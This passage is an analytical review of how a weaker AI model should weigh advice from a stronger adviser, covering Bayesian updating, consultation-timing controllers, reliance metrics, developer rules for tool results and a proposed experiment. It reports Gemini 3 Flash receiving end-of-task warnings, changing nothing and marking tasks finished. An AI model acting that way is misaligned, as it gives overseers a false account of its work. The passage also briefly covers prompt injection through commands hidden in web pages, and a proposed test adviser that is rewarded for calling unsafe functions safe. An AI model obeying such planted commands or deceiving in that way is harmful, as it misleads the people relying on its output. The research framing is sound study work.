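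The pass is therefore evidence against the advice, lowering the chance that the advice is right from 90 to 82 per cent. It also raises the chance that the test is inadequate from 50 to 91 per cent, because 50 of the 55 passing tests couldn't have caught the fault. Anthropic is right that the pass is evidence of an inadequate test, but wrong that it shows nothing about the advice.

How much a pass should count depends on how likely the test would be to pass if the adviser were right.

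| Chance of a pass if the adviser is right | Chance the adviser is right after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% |

If a timing fault shows up once in 10,000 runs, a single clean run is almost no evidence against the adviser. But 50,000 clean runs under realistic conditions would lower the chance that the adviser is right to about 6 per cent. A model that followed the rule literally would ignore those runs too.

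The rule may still do more good than harm, because the working model often writes both the code and the test. A model that hasn't thought about threads will write a single-threaded test. It could check whether the test detects the fault the adviser describes by deliberately adding that fault and running the test again. If the test still passes, the earlier pass was no evidence against the advice.

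When a recommended step fails, the advice isn't necessarily wrong either, because the working model may have carried out the step badly. Suppose 90 of every 100 recommended steps are good, the model botches a fifth of the good ones, and the bad ones always fail. Then 18 good steps and 10 bad ones will fail, so about 64 per cent of the failed steps were good advice. Anthropic's instruction to "adapt" is therefore better than an instruction to reject the advice after one failure.

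### When should the working model ask?

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) studied how much the timing of advice matters. Gemini 3 Flash did the work and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro advised it. A separate controller called ARIA decided whether to consult the adviser before each step, whenever progress stalled, and just before the final submission.

ARIA takes account of how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the adviser has already helped. With four stages of progress, three kinds of output and two possibilities for earlier help, there are 24 situations. For each one, ARIA learned from practice tasks whether asking or carrying on led to a higher average score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software faults, the score was

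(1 if the task is solved, otherwise 0) − 0.029 × (number of consultations)

A consultation was therefore worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by about three percentage points. The researchers didn't retrain either Gemini model. They then tested ARIA three times on 50 tasks it hadn't practised on.

| Who decides when to ask | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
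| Nobody, Flash works alone | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| The model coordinating the work | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| A fixed rule based on Anthropic's guidance | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Nobody, Pro does the whole task | 0 | 62.0% | $45.90 |

ARIA closed about two thirds of the gap between the two models at less than half the cost of using Pro throughout. When the coordinating model decided when to request advice, it did so only 0.41 times per task, and mostly late. Yet these requests helped about as much as six times as many made at random moments, so the main problem seems to have been that it made too few.

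With a limit of four consultations, a system that asked at every opportunity solved only 34.0 per cent of tasks, probably because it often ran out of calls before the final review, where ARIA made more than half of its own. With a limit of ten, it solved 54.7 per cent but cost about a quarter more than ARIA. ARIA's advantage also depended on the kind of work. On Terminal-Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks, ARIA and the fixed rule both solved 34.7 per cent.

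Anthropic also found that working models tend to ask too rarely on coding tasks. An early reminder to consult the adviser raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 percentage points, but made no measurable difference to Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where a model would normally first ask at its seventh turn or later, success was 3 to 4 points lower with the reminder. The adviser may have had too little information that early.

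### Advice that the model ignored

Even well-timed advice was sometimes ignored. Sowietzki and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the main cause of each failed run. On SWE-bench, it labelled ignored advice as the main cause of 58 per cent of ARIA's failures, 47 per cent under the fixed rule and 16 per cent with random timing. It never used that label when the coordinating model decided when to ask, but those runs contained little advice to ignore.

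The researchers checked 40 of the labels by hand and agreed with 35, including only seven of the ten from ARIA's runs. In every checked run where the final consultation warned that the work was off track, Flash received the warning but changed nothing and marked the task as finished.

Following the advice wouldn't have prevented every failure attributed to ignoring it. If it had, ARIA would have solved about 78 per cent of the tasks, far more than the 62 per cent Pro solved alone. Pro was also judging its own advice, so it may have attributed too many failures to Flash. Pro labelled only failed runs, so the 58 per cent figure doesn't measure how often Flash succeeded by ignoring bad advice.

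Still, ignoring so many warnings from a much stronger model looks like too little deference, whereas the studies of source labels suggest too much. One likely reason is that advice takes more work to follow in some settings than in others. In a label study, a model can finish by adopting the suggested answer to a short question. A warning at the end of a coding task means reopening work that looks complete. Flash ignored advice most often at that final stage, 36 to 40 per cent of the time. On a customer-service test, where most of the advice came partway through a conversation, the rate stayed below 7 per cent. A tendency to do whatever finishes the task soonest could lead a model both to accept a wrong answer in a label study and to ignore a correct warning in a coding task.

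The methods also tend to reveal opposite mistakes. Giving a model wrong answers shows when it defers too much, and examining its failures after mostly good advice shows when it defers too little. Suppose a model follows 60 per cent of all advice regardless of quality, and 90 pieces in 100 are good. It will ignore 36 good pieces and follow six bad ones, so it defers both too little and too much. Telling it to be more sceptical would make it follow fewer bad pieces but ignore more good ones. To measure both mistakes in one model, a developer could give it good and bad advice at the beginning and end of the same tasks.

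Another approach is to retrain the working model. Sowietzki and colleagues describe SWE-Protégé, by Kon and colleagues (2026), as training a small software-engineering model to recognise when it needs expert help and to act on the guidance. ARIA addresses only when the model needs help and leaves its response to advice unchanged. Training that response could stop the model from ignoring warnings, but it could also produce a model like Lackey's Quinn, who believes whatever his friend tells him. If the expert is nearly always right during training, a model that learns to follow all advice will do almost as well as one that learns to judge it. As with Zhou and colleagues' models, the training should therefore include some tasks on which the expert is wrong and the working model has the evidence to notice.

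### Developers' rules for input from other agents

The companies that train these models also publish general rules for their behavior. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. When one copy of Claude directs others, it is their operator or user, so they can take instructions from it. The directing copy should treat anything they send back, including instructions, as information.

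A model's authority depends on its role, not its capability. A strong model that directs a weaker one can tell it to use eight threads. If the same strong model is only an adviser, its plan arrives as the result of a tool call, which the constitution treats as information rather than an instruction. An operator who uses Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the working model to give that information serious weight, but the authority still comes from the operator.

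Anthropic gives less guidance on how far to believe such claims. It says Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This combines Hume's demand for experience with default trust, since a tool becomes well established by working. A new AI adviser falls somewhere between these two examples. Anthropic also allows Claude to treat other agents with suspicion once it is clear that they are adversarial or mean harm, but a capable deceiver will try to hide this.

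Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It can be less wary of text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator or Anthropic if that text is a request for more caution. The same asymmetry would make sense for the customer records, because obeying a false message to stop the parallel run wastes some time, while obeying a false message to start it could corrupt the count.

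OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains its Chain of Command, which settles whose instructions a model should follow. The commentator thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the levels in the February 2025 version, from highest to lowest, as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. A ranking like this can stop a model from obeying instructions in a document, but it doesn't show how likely the document is to be true. For example, a test log may have no authority to instruct a model but still be the best evidence available about a function.

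Training a model to disregard instructions in tool results could also lead it to disregard advice, which often takes the form of instructions. It might ignore "put a lock around the counter" along with the commands that attackers hide in web pages. That probably wasn't the main problem in ARIA, where the advice before each step arrived as part of the next instruction. A developer could check for this effect by sending the same advice as a tool result in some trials and in the operator's message in others, then comparing how often the working model acts on it.

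## How could a rule of deference be written down and tested?

If a developer instructs a model to give advice "serious weight" without specifying how much, they can't easily test whether the model has followed the instruction. A testable rule has to specify what information the model should use and how. Each of the main positions on testimony suggests such a rule, though its defenders would want to add qualifications.

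| Rule | What the recipient needs | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless there is a defeater | A list of defeaters and a way to notice them | It trusts a source with no record as much as one with a good record |
| Accept only with a record | Marked past answers on this kind of question, and a pass mark | Its behaviour changes abruptly when the record reaches the pass mark |
| Replace one's own view | A way to recognise an authority and the limits of its domain | Its earlier confidence makes no difference |
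| Weigh by estimated reliability | Its own estimate, the source's accuracy and the pattern of the source's errors | Its confidence shifts gradually with the record and with its own estimate |
| Check when the expected benefit exceeds the cost | The same, plus the price of a check and the cost of a mistake | Higher stakes change what it does without changing what it believes |

Suppose a small model gives a function a 30 per cent chance of being safe, and a larger model that has been right about 46 of 50 similar functions says it is safe. If the small model accepts claims only from a model that got at least 45 right, it will accept this one, but it would reject the claim if the larger model had got only 44 right. If it uses Bayes' rule, it will be 83 per cent confident that the function is safe after a record of 46, and 76 per cent confident after 44. If it had started at 5 per cent, Bayes'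 rule would raise its confidence to only 38 per cent after a record of 46. If it replaced its own view with the larger model's, it would be 92 per cent confident from either starting point. If it accepted claims by default, it would ignore the record, but would stop if the reply named the wrong version of the library.

The rule about checking uses the probability produced by the rule about weighing. Suppose the small model assigns an 83 per cent probability that the function is safe to run in parallel. Running it that way saves £20 if it is safe, and repairing the records costs £50 if it isn't. A test that always finds the fault would prevent an average loss of £8.50, so it is worth buying for less than that. If repairs cost only £5, the test is worth 85p. ARIA applied a similar rule to requests for advice, by subtracting a charge for each consultation from the expected gain.

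### A working version of the weighing rule

Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, describe a system that estimates how often each adviser is right on questions like the current one, and how often the model itself is. It updates these estimates whenever someone verifies an answer. It then reduces the attention the model pays to less reliable advisers, and lets the model consult them only if its trust in the best one is at least

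T* = δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

where κ is the model's accuracy alone, ρ is its accuracy with trustworthy advice, and δ is the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. If these are 70, 90 and 20 per cent, the threshold is 0.5. A model that is right 85 per cent of the time alone needs an adviser it trusts at 0.8. This is the break-even formula from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* in different symbols.

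The researchers replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent wrong ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on the harder of two task sets.

| Share of misleading answers | No advice | Advice without the system | Advice with the system | Questions on which it consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

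When Feng and colleagues made the model consult on every question, its accuracy eventually fell below what it achieved alone, so ranking the advisers isn't enough when all of them are bad. The misleading answers also appeared among the ones the system learned from, whereas an adviser that misled only where nobody checked would keep its high reliability estimate.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI and found that 16 measured the accuracy of the final decisions. Recipients with very different faults can be equally accurate. Suppose a small model and its adviser answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 60 and are right on 55 of those. They disagree on the other 40, and the adviser is right on 30 of those.

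| Recipient | Good advice followed (of 30) | Bad advice rejected (of 10) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 30 | 0 | 85% |
| Careless | 24 | 6 | 85% |
| Wary | 22 | 8 | 85% |

If a worse adviser were right in only 10 of the 40 disagreements and the recipients kept the same habits, they would get about 10, 26 and 31 of those questions right. A developer who had looked only at the 85 per cent figure would not have expected this. A test should report both the share of good advice that a recipient follows after disagreeing, which Raees and Papangelis call relative AI reliance, and the share of bad advice it rejects, which they call relative self-reliance.

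*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes following advice too often or too rarely from following it on the wrong occasions. Suppose the small model has a relevant file that the adviser hasn't seen in 10 of the 40 disagreements. It is right in eight of those, but in only two of the other 30. Its best policy is to keep its own answer only when it has such a file, which gives 91 right answers overall, six more than each of the three recipients gets.

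The recipient that always defers loses all six answers by following advice too often. The careless recipient follows advice in 28 disagreements. If it followed advice equally often but chose the occasions well, it would get about 4.3 more answers right, so only 1.7 of its loss comes from how often it follows advice. Telling it to trust the adviser more would do little good. The wary recipient follows advice in 24 disagreements and loses about 5.2 answers by following it too rarely.

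### Does a written rule improve judgement?

A rule can make a model give way less often without making it any better at telling when to give way. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested this by having simulated users challenge seven models on questions that each model had consistently answered correctly or consistently answered wrongly. The users pushed for a wrong answer in the first case and the right answer in the second. The researchers scored each model's ability to tell the two apart as

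d′ = z(share of right challenges accepted) − z(share of wrong challenges accepted)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A separate score, c, measures how ready the model is to give way at all. In the example above, d′ is about 1.1 for the careless recipient and 1.5 for the wary one. The two GPT-6 models in the experiment scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek and the three Ministral models stayed below 0.9.

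Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived re-examination. When the user claimed authority, this instruction cut Llama 3.3 70B's acceptance of wrong challenges from 97 to 11 per cent, but also cut its acceptance of right ones from 99 to 38 per cent. On some measures, Llama got better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, though partly because it had accepted almost all of them before. GPT-6 Luna accepted fewer challenges of both kinds but got no better at telling them apart, and Ministral 3B barely changed.

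The models did much better with a rule about actions. As customer-support agents, they were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never broke this rule, including Llama, which abandoned correct answers in at least 96 per cent of conversations in which a user challenged it. They may have done better because the rule had a clear condition that they could check. A developer could write the coding model's rule in the same form, for example by allowing a parallel run only after a particular test has passed. The developer should measure what the model runs as well as what it says.

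### Weight of advice and calibration

Counting accepted and rejected answers works poorly for numerical estimates, because a recipient can move part of the way. Psychologists therefore use the weight of advice, which *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* defines as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the small model first estimates that a job will take 40 minutes, the adviser says 80, and the small model settles on 52, it has given the advice a weight of 0.3, because it moved 12 of the 40 minutes towards the adviser's estimate. People typically average 0.3 too. That average can mean that everyone moved 30 per cent of the way, or that three in ten adopted the advice completely and the rest ignored it, so a test should show the whole distribution. The best weight depends on how accurate each side is, so it isn't always 0.5. If neither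 side is biased, their errors are independent, and the adviser's typical error is half the small model's, the best weight is 0.8.

For probabilities, a researcher can compare the actual change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule requires. If a recipient is 80 per cent sure of its answer and an adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63 per cent. A fall to 40 per cent would be about 2.4 times as large as it should be. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* by telling models how accurate a fictitious adviser was, and found that the models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. Gemma 3 12B also changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the researchers hid its first answer, but only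 13.1 per cent when they showed it. Two laboratories could therefore get very different figures for the same model's deference if only one of them showed the model its first answer.

A recipient is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a recipient that gives every function a 70 per cent chance of being safe is perfectly calibrated if 70 per cent of them are. The Brier score also rewards telling safe functions from unsafe ones. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), so lower is better. The recipient that always said 70 per cent would score 0.21, while one that was 95 per cent confident in each answer and right 95 per cent of the time would score about 0.05.

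### A benchmark with a computable best choice

None of these measures takes account of what a mistake or a check costs. Regret does. Chu and Huang define it as the extra expected cost of an action compared with the best action, given the evidence the recipient had when it chose. A good decision with an unlucky result therefore has no regret. (In the earlier work on track records, regret meant mistakes beyond those of the best source.)

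Each of Chu and Huang's 324 scenarios requires three decisions about an unreliable partner. In one, a model has to complete a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. The partner has a 70 per cent chance of being good at each type. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it is good and 30 per cent if it isn't. For each job, the model can delegate to the partner for free and see the result, or pay for a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. A failure on the last job costs 12, and the backup costs 3.5.

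If the partner succeeds on the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises to 87.5 per cent. But a software change then has a 40 per cent chance of redrawing its ability at X, with good and bad equally likely, which lowers the chance that it is good to 72.5 per cent. The partner then has a 73.5 per cent chance of completing the last job, so delegating costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, which is less than the backup costs. If the partner fails on the first job, delegating the last one costs 5.88 on average, so the backup is better. What happens on the Y job should make no difference. The researchers worked backwards like this to calculate the best choice at every point in every scenario.

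The table shows how often each of the seven models made the best choice at all three stages. The regret column gives average regret as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst available actions. The last two columns cover 74 scenarios that begin with an optional test, which was worth buying in 42 and not in 32.

| Model | All three choices right | Regret | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
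|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.72 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.19 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 2.96 | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.68 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 7.99 | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.19 | 14 | 5 |

Gemini made the best choices more often than DeepSeek, but its regret was three times as high. This is partly because an unreadable reply ended a scenario and counted as a failure. The number of stages DeepSeek never reached implies that at least 41 of its 72 failed scenarios ended this way, so its judgement was probably better than its accuracy suggests.

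The test that cost 0.30 and saved only 0.046 on average had a regret of about 0.25, because running it raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Across the benchmark, 61 of the 108 needless tests would have saved nothing even if free, because no result could have changed the best later choice.

The models that bought too many tests could also miss cheaper ways to learn. In seven pairs of scenarios, a model could learn about its partner either by buying an audit or by giving the partner work and watching the result. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the worthwhile audit all seven times but never chose the work that would have taught it something. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by how often an agent pays to verify a partner, compared with a version of itself that has no memory. This is a reasonable measure of caution, but it can't show whether the checks were worth their price.

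More accurate beliefs didn't always lead to better choices either. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities for the partner's current state. Across 396 comparisons of valid choices made with and without these probabilities after the same events, the probabilities corrected 18 wrong choices and made 10 correct ones wrong. The models had made most of the 396 choices correctly without help, so there was little room to improve. Still, a developer can't assume that a model with a good estimate of its adviser's reliability will use it well.

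The benchmark gives every model the rules that govern its partner, so it can't show how well a model would estimate an adviser's reliability from scratch. It also ran each scenario only once per model, and three decisions are too few for a long reputation to develop.

### What happens when everyone follows the same rule?

A rule that works for one recipient may work differently when the recipient's sources follow it too. *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013) models a network of scientists who each study one pill and ask their contacts about the others. Each scientist's method eventually gives the right answer about their own pill. For any other pill, they might adopt the view of a random contact, of a random contact who studies that pill, or of the contact closest in the network to someone who does. Mayo-Wilson calls the scientists who trust a random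 contact Reidians, after Thomas Reid. Each rule also has a version in which scientists follow the majority of the relevant contacts.

If nobody is ever misunderstood, even a community of Reidians eventually reaches the truth about everything. A correct answer spreads from an expert through the whole network, and once everyone agrees, nobody has a different view to adopt. Agents who follow the majority of all their contacts can fail to reach the truth, because a few scientists who mostly talk to each other may keep confirming a false belief forever. The results for Reidians and two other rules still hold when agents are bad at recognising experts, as long as their chance of recognising one doesn't shrink too quickly.

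Mayo-Wilson also simulated about 4,500 random networks of 50 to 100 scientists. On hard questions, Reidians learned as quickly as scientists who sought out experts, because finding the answer took far longer than spreading it. But when there was miscommunication, Reidians made the most errors, followed by scientists who trusted experts, and then by those who followed the contact nearest to an expert. Scientists who followed the majority of their nearest contacts made the fewest.

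Errors build up as an answer passes from one model to another, as in the game of telephone. If each retelling reverses a yes-or-no answer 5 per cent of the time, an answer that starts out correct is wrong about 17 per cent of the time after four retellings. A small model should therefore prefer an adviser that tested the function over one that got its answer from another model, even if both are usually accurate.

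The conditions in Mayo-Wilson's model favour default trust. Its experts always find the truth in the end, and its scientists suffer no harm from holding a false belief for years. The small AI model, however, may corrupt two million records on its first mistake. Mayo-Wilson also treats lies as random reversals, like misunderstandings, but a real liar would choose which answers to reverse. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) adds some of what is missing. It describes a network whose members can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it, and uses regret as its main measure.

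### A proposed experiment

These studies don't vary a source's real ability, its reputation, its incentives and the recipient's power to check, all in one experiment. The following design is a proposal for doing so. The recipient is a small model that judges 70 per cent of functions correctly. The researchers vary four things, which gives 16 conditions:

- The advice comes from a stronger model that is right 95 per cent of the time, or from one that is right 70 per cent of the time.
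- The message carries the real adviser's name or the other adviser's name. The recipient knows which name belongs to the stronger model.
- The recipient can pay for a test of the function, or no test is available because the fault would be in a closed library.
- The adviser reports its honest verdict, or it earns a reward for saying "safe" and reports some unsafe functions as safe. The recipient knows whether there is a reward.

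Every message also includes the real adviser's marked answers to 20 earlier questions that were testable and had no reward at stake. Before the advice arrives, the researchers record the recipient's own answer and confidence. The recipient then chooses whether to run the function in parallel, run it one call at a time, or buy a test if it can.

When the advisers are correctly named and honest, and their claims can be tested, four of the five rules favour the stronger adviser, while default acceptance treats both advisers alike. The other conditions show how those four rules differ.

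| Rule | The name and the record disagree | No test is available | The adviser gains from saying "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless there is a defeater | Accepts either adviser | Accepts as before | Returns to its own answer |
| Accept only with a record | Follows the record | Returns to its own answer, because the record covers only testable claims | Accepts as before |
| Replace one's own view | Follows the name | Accepts as before | Accepts as before |
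| Weigh by estimated reliability | Mostly follows the record | Moves less towards the adviser | Discounts "safe" but not "unsafe" |
| Check when it pays | Buys more tests when the record is poor | Runs in parallel only if a mistake would be cheap | Tests "safe" more often than "unsafe" |

These predictions apply to simple versions of the rules. A defender of preemption could say that a known reward disqualifies an authority, and would then predict that the recipient goes back to its own answer. The other conditions would still distinguish the rules, because the recipient's earlier confidence should affect a recipient that weighs advice but not one that replaces its own view.

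The researchers should use the advisers' real mistakes, because Kawada and Kellis found that models accept errors like their own far more readily than other errors. But strong advisers rarely make mistakes. If the models' errors are independent, a test of 1,000 functions will include only about 35 where the honest stronger adviser is wrong and the recipient is right. The estimate of how often the recipient rejects bad advice would then have a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points. Reducing that to about seven points would take 200 such cases, or about 5,700 functions.

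The researchers could first run a program that follows each rule exactly, to find out what scores to expect. They could then test the small model with no rule and with each rule in its instructions. This would show which rule the model's ordinary behaviour resembles, and whether a written rule helps the model tell good advice from bad or only makes it more or less willing to accept advice.

The design's main weakness is that someone has to know whether the claims the recipient can't test are true, so those claims are only stand-ins for claims that nobody can check. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that excessive reliance is harder to detect where there is no clear standard for a correct answer. The experiment could show how a recipient treats advice it can't check, but not how accurate or honest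 the adviser is when no one else can check the advice either.

The researchers could reduce this problem by asking about newly released libraries and scoring the answers a year later, when users have had time to find the faults. Nobody would know the answers when the adviser gave its verdicts, so the adviser couldn't have learned them in training. However, the researchers would still score "safe" as correct for a faulty library if nobody had found the fault.
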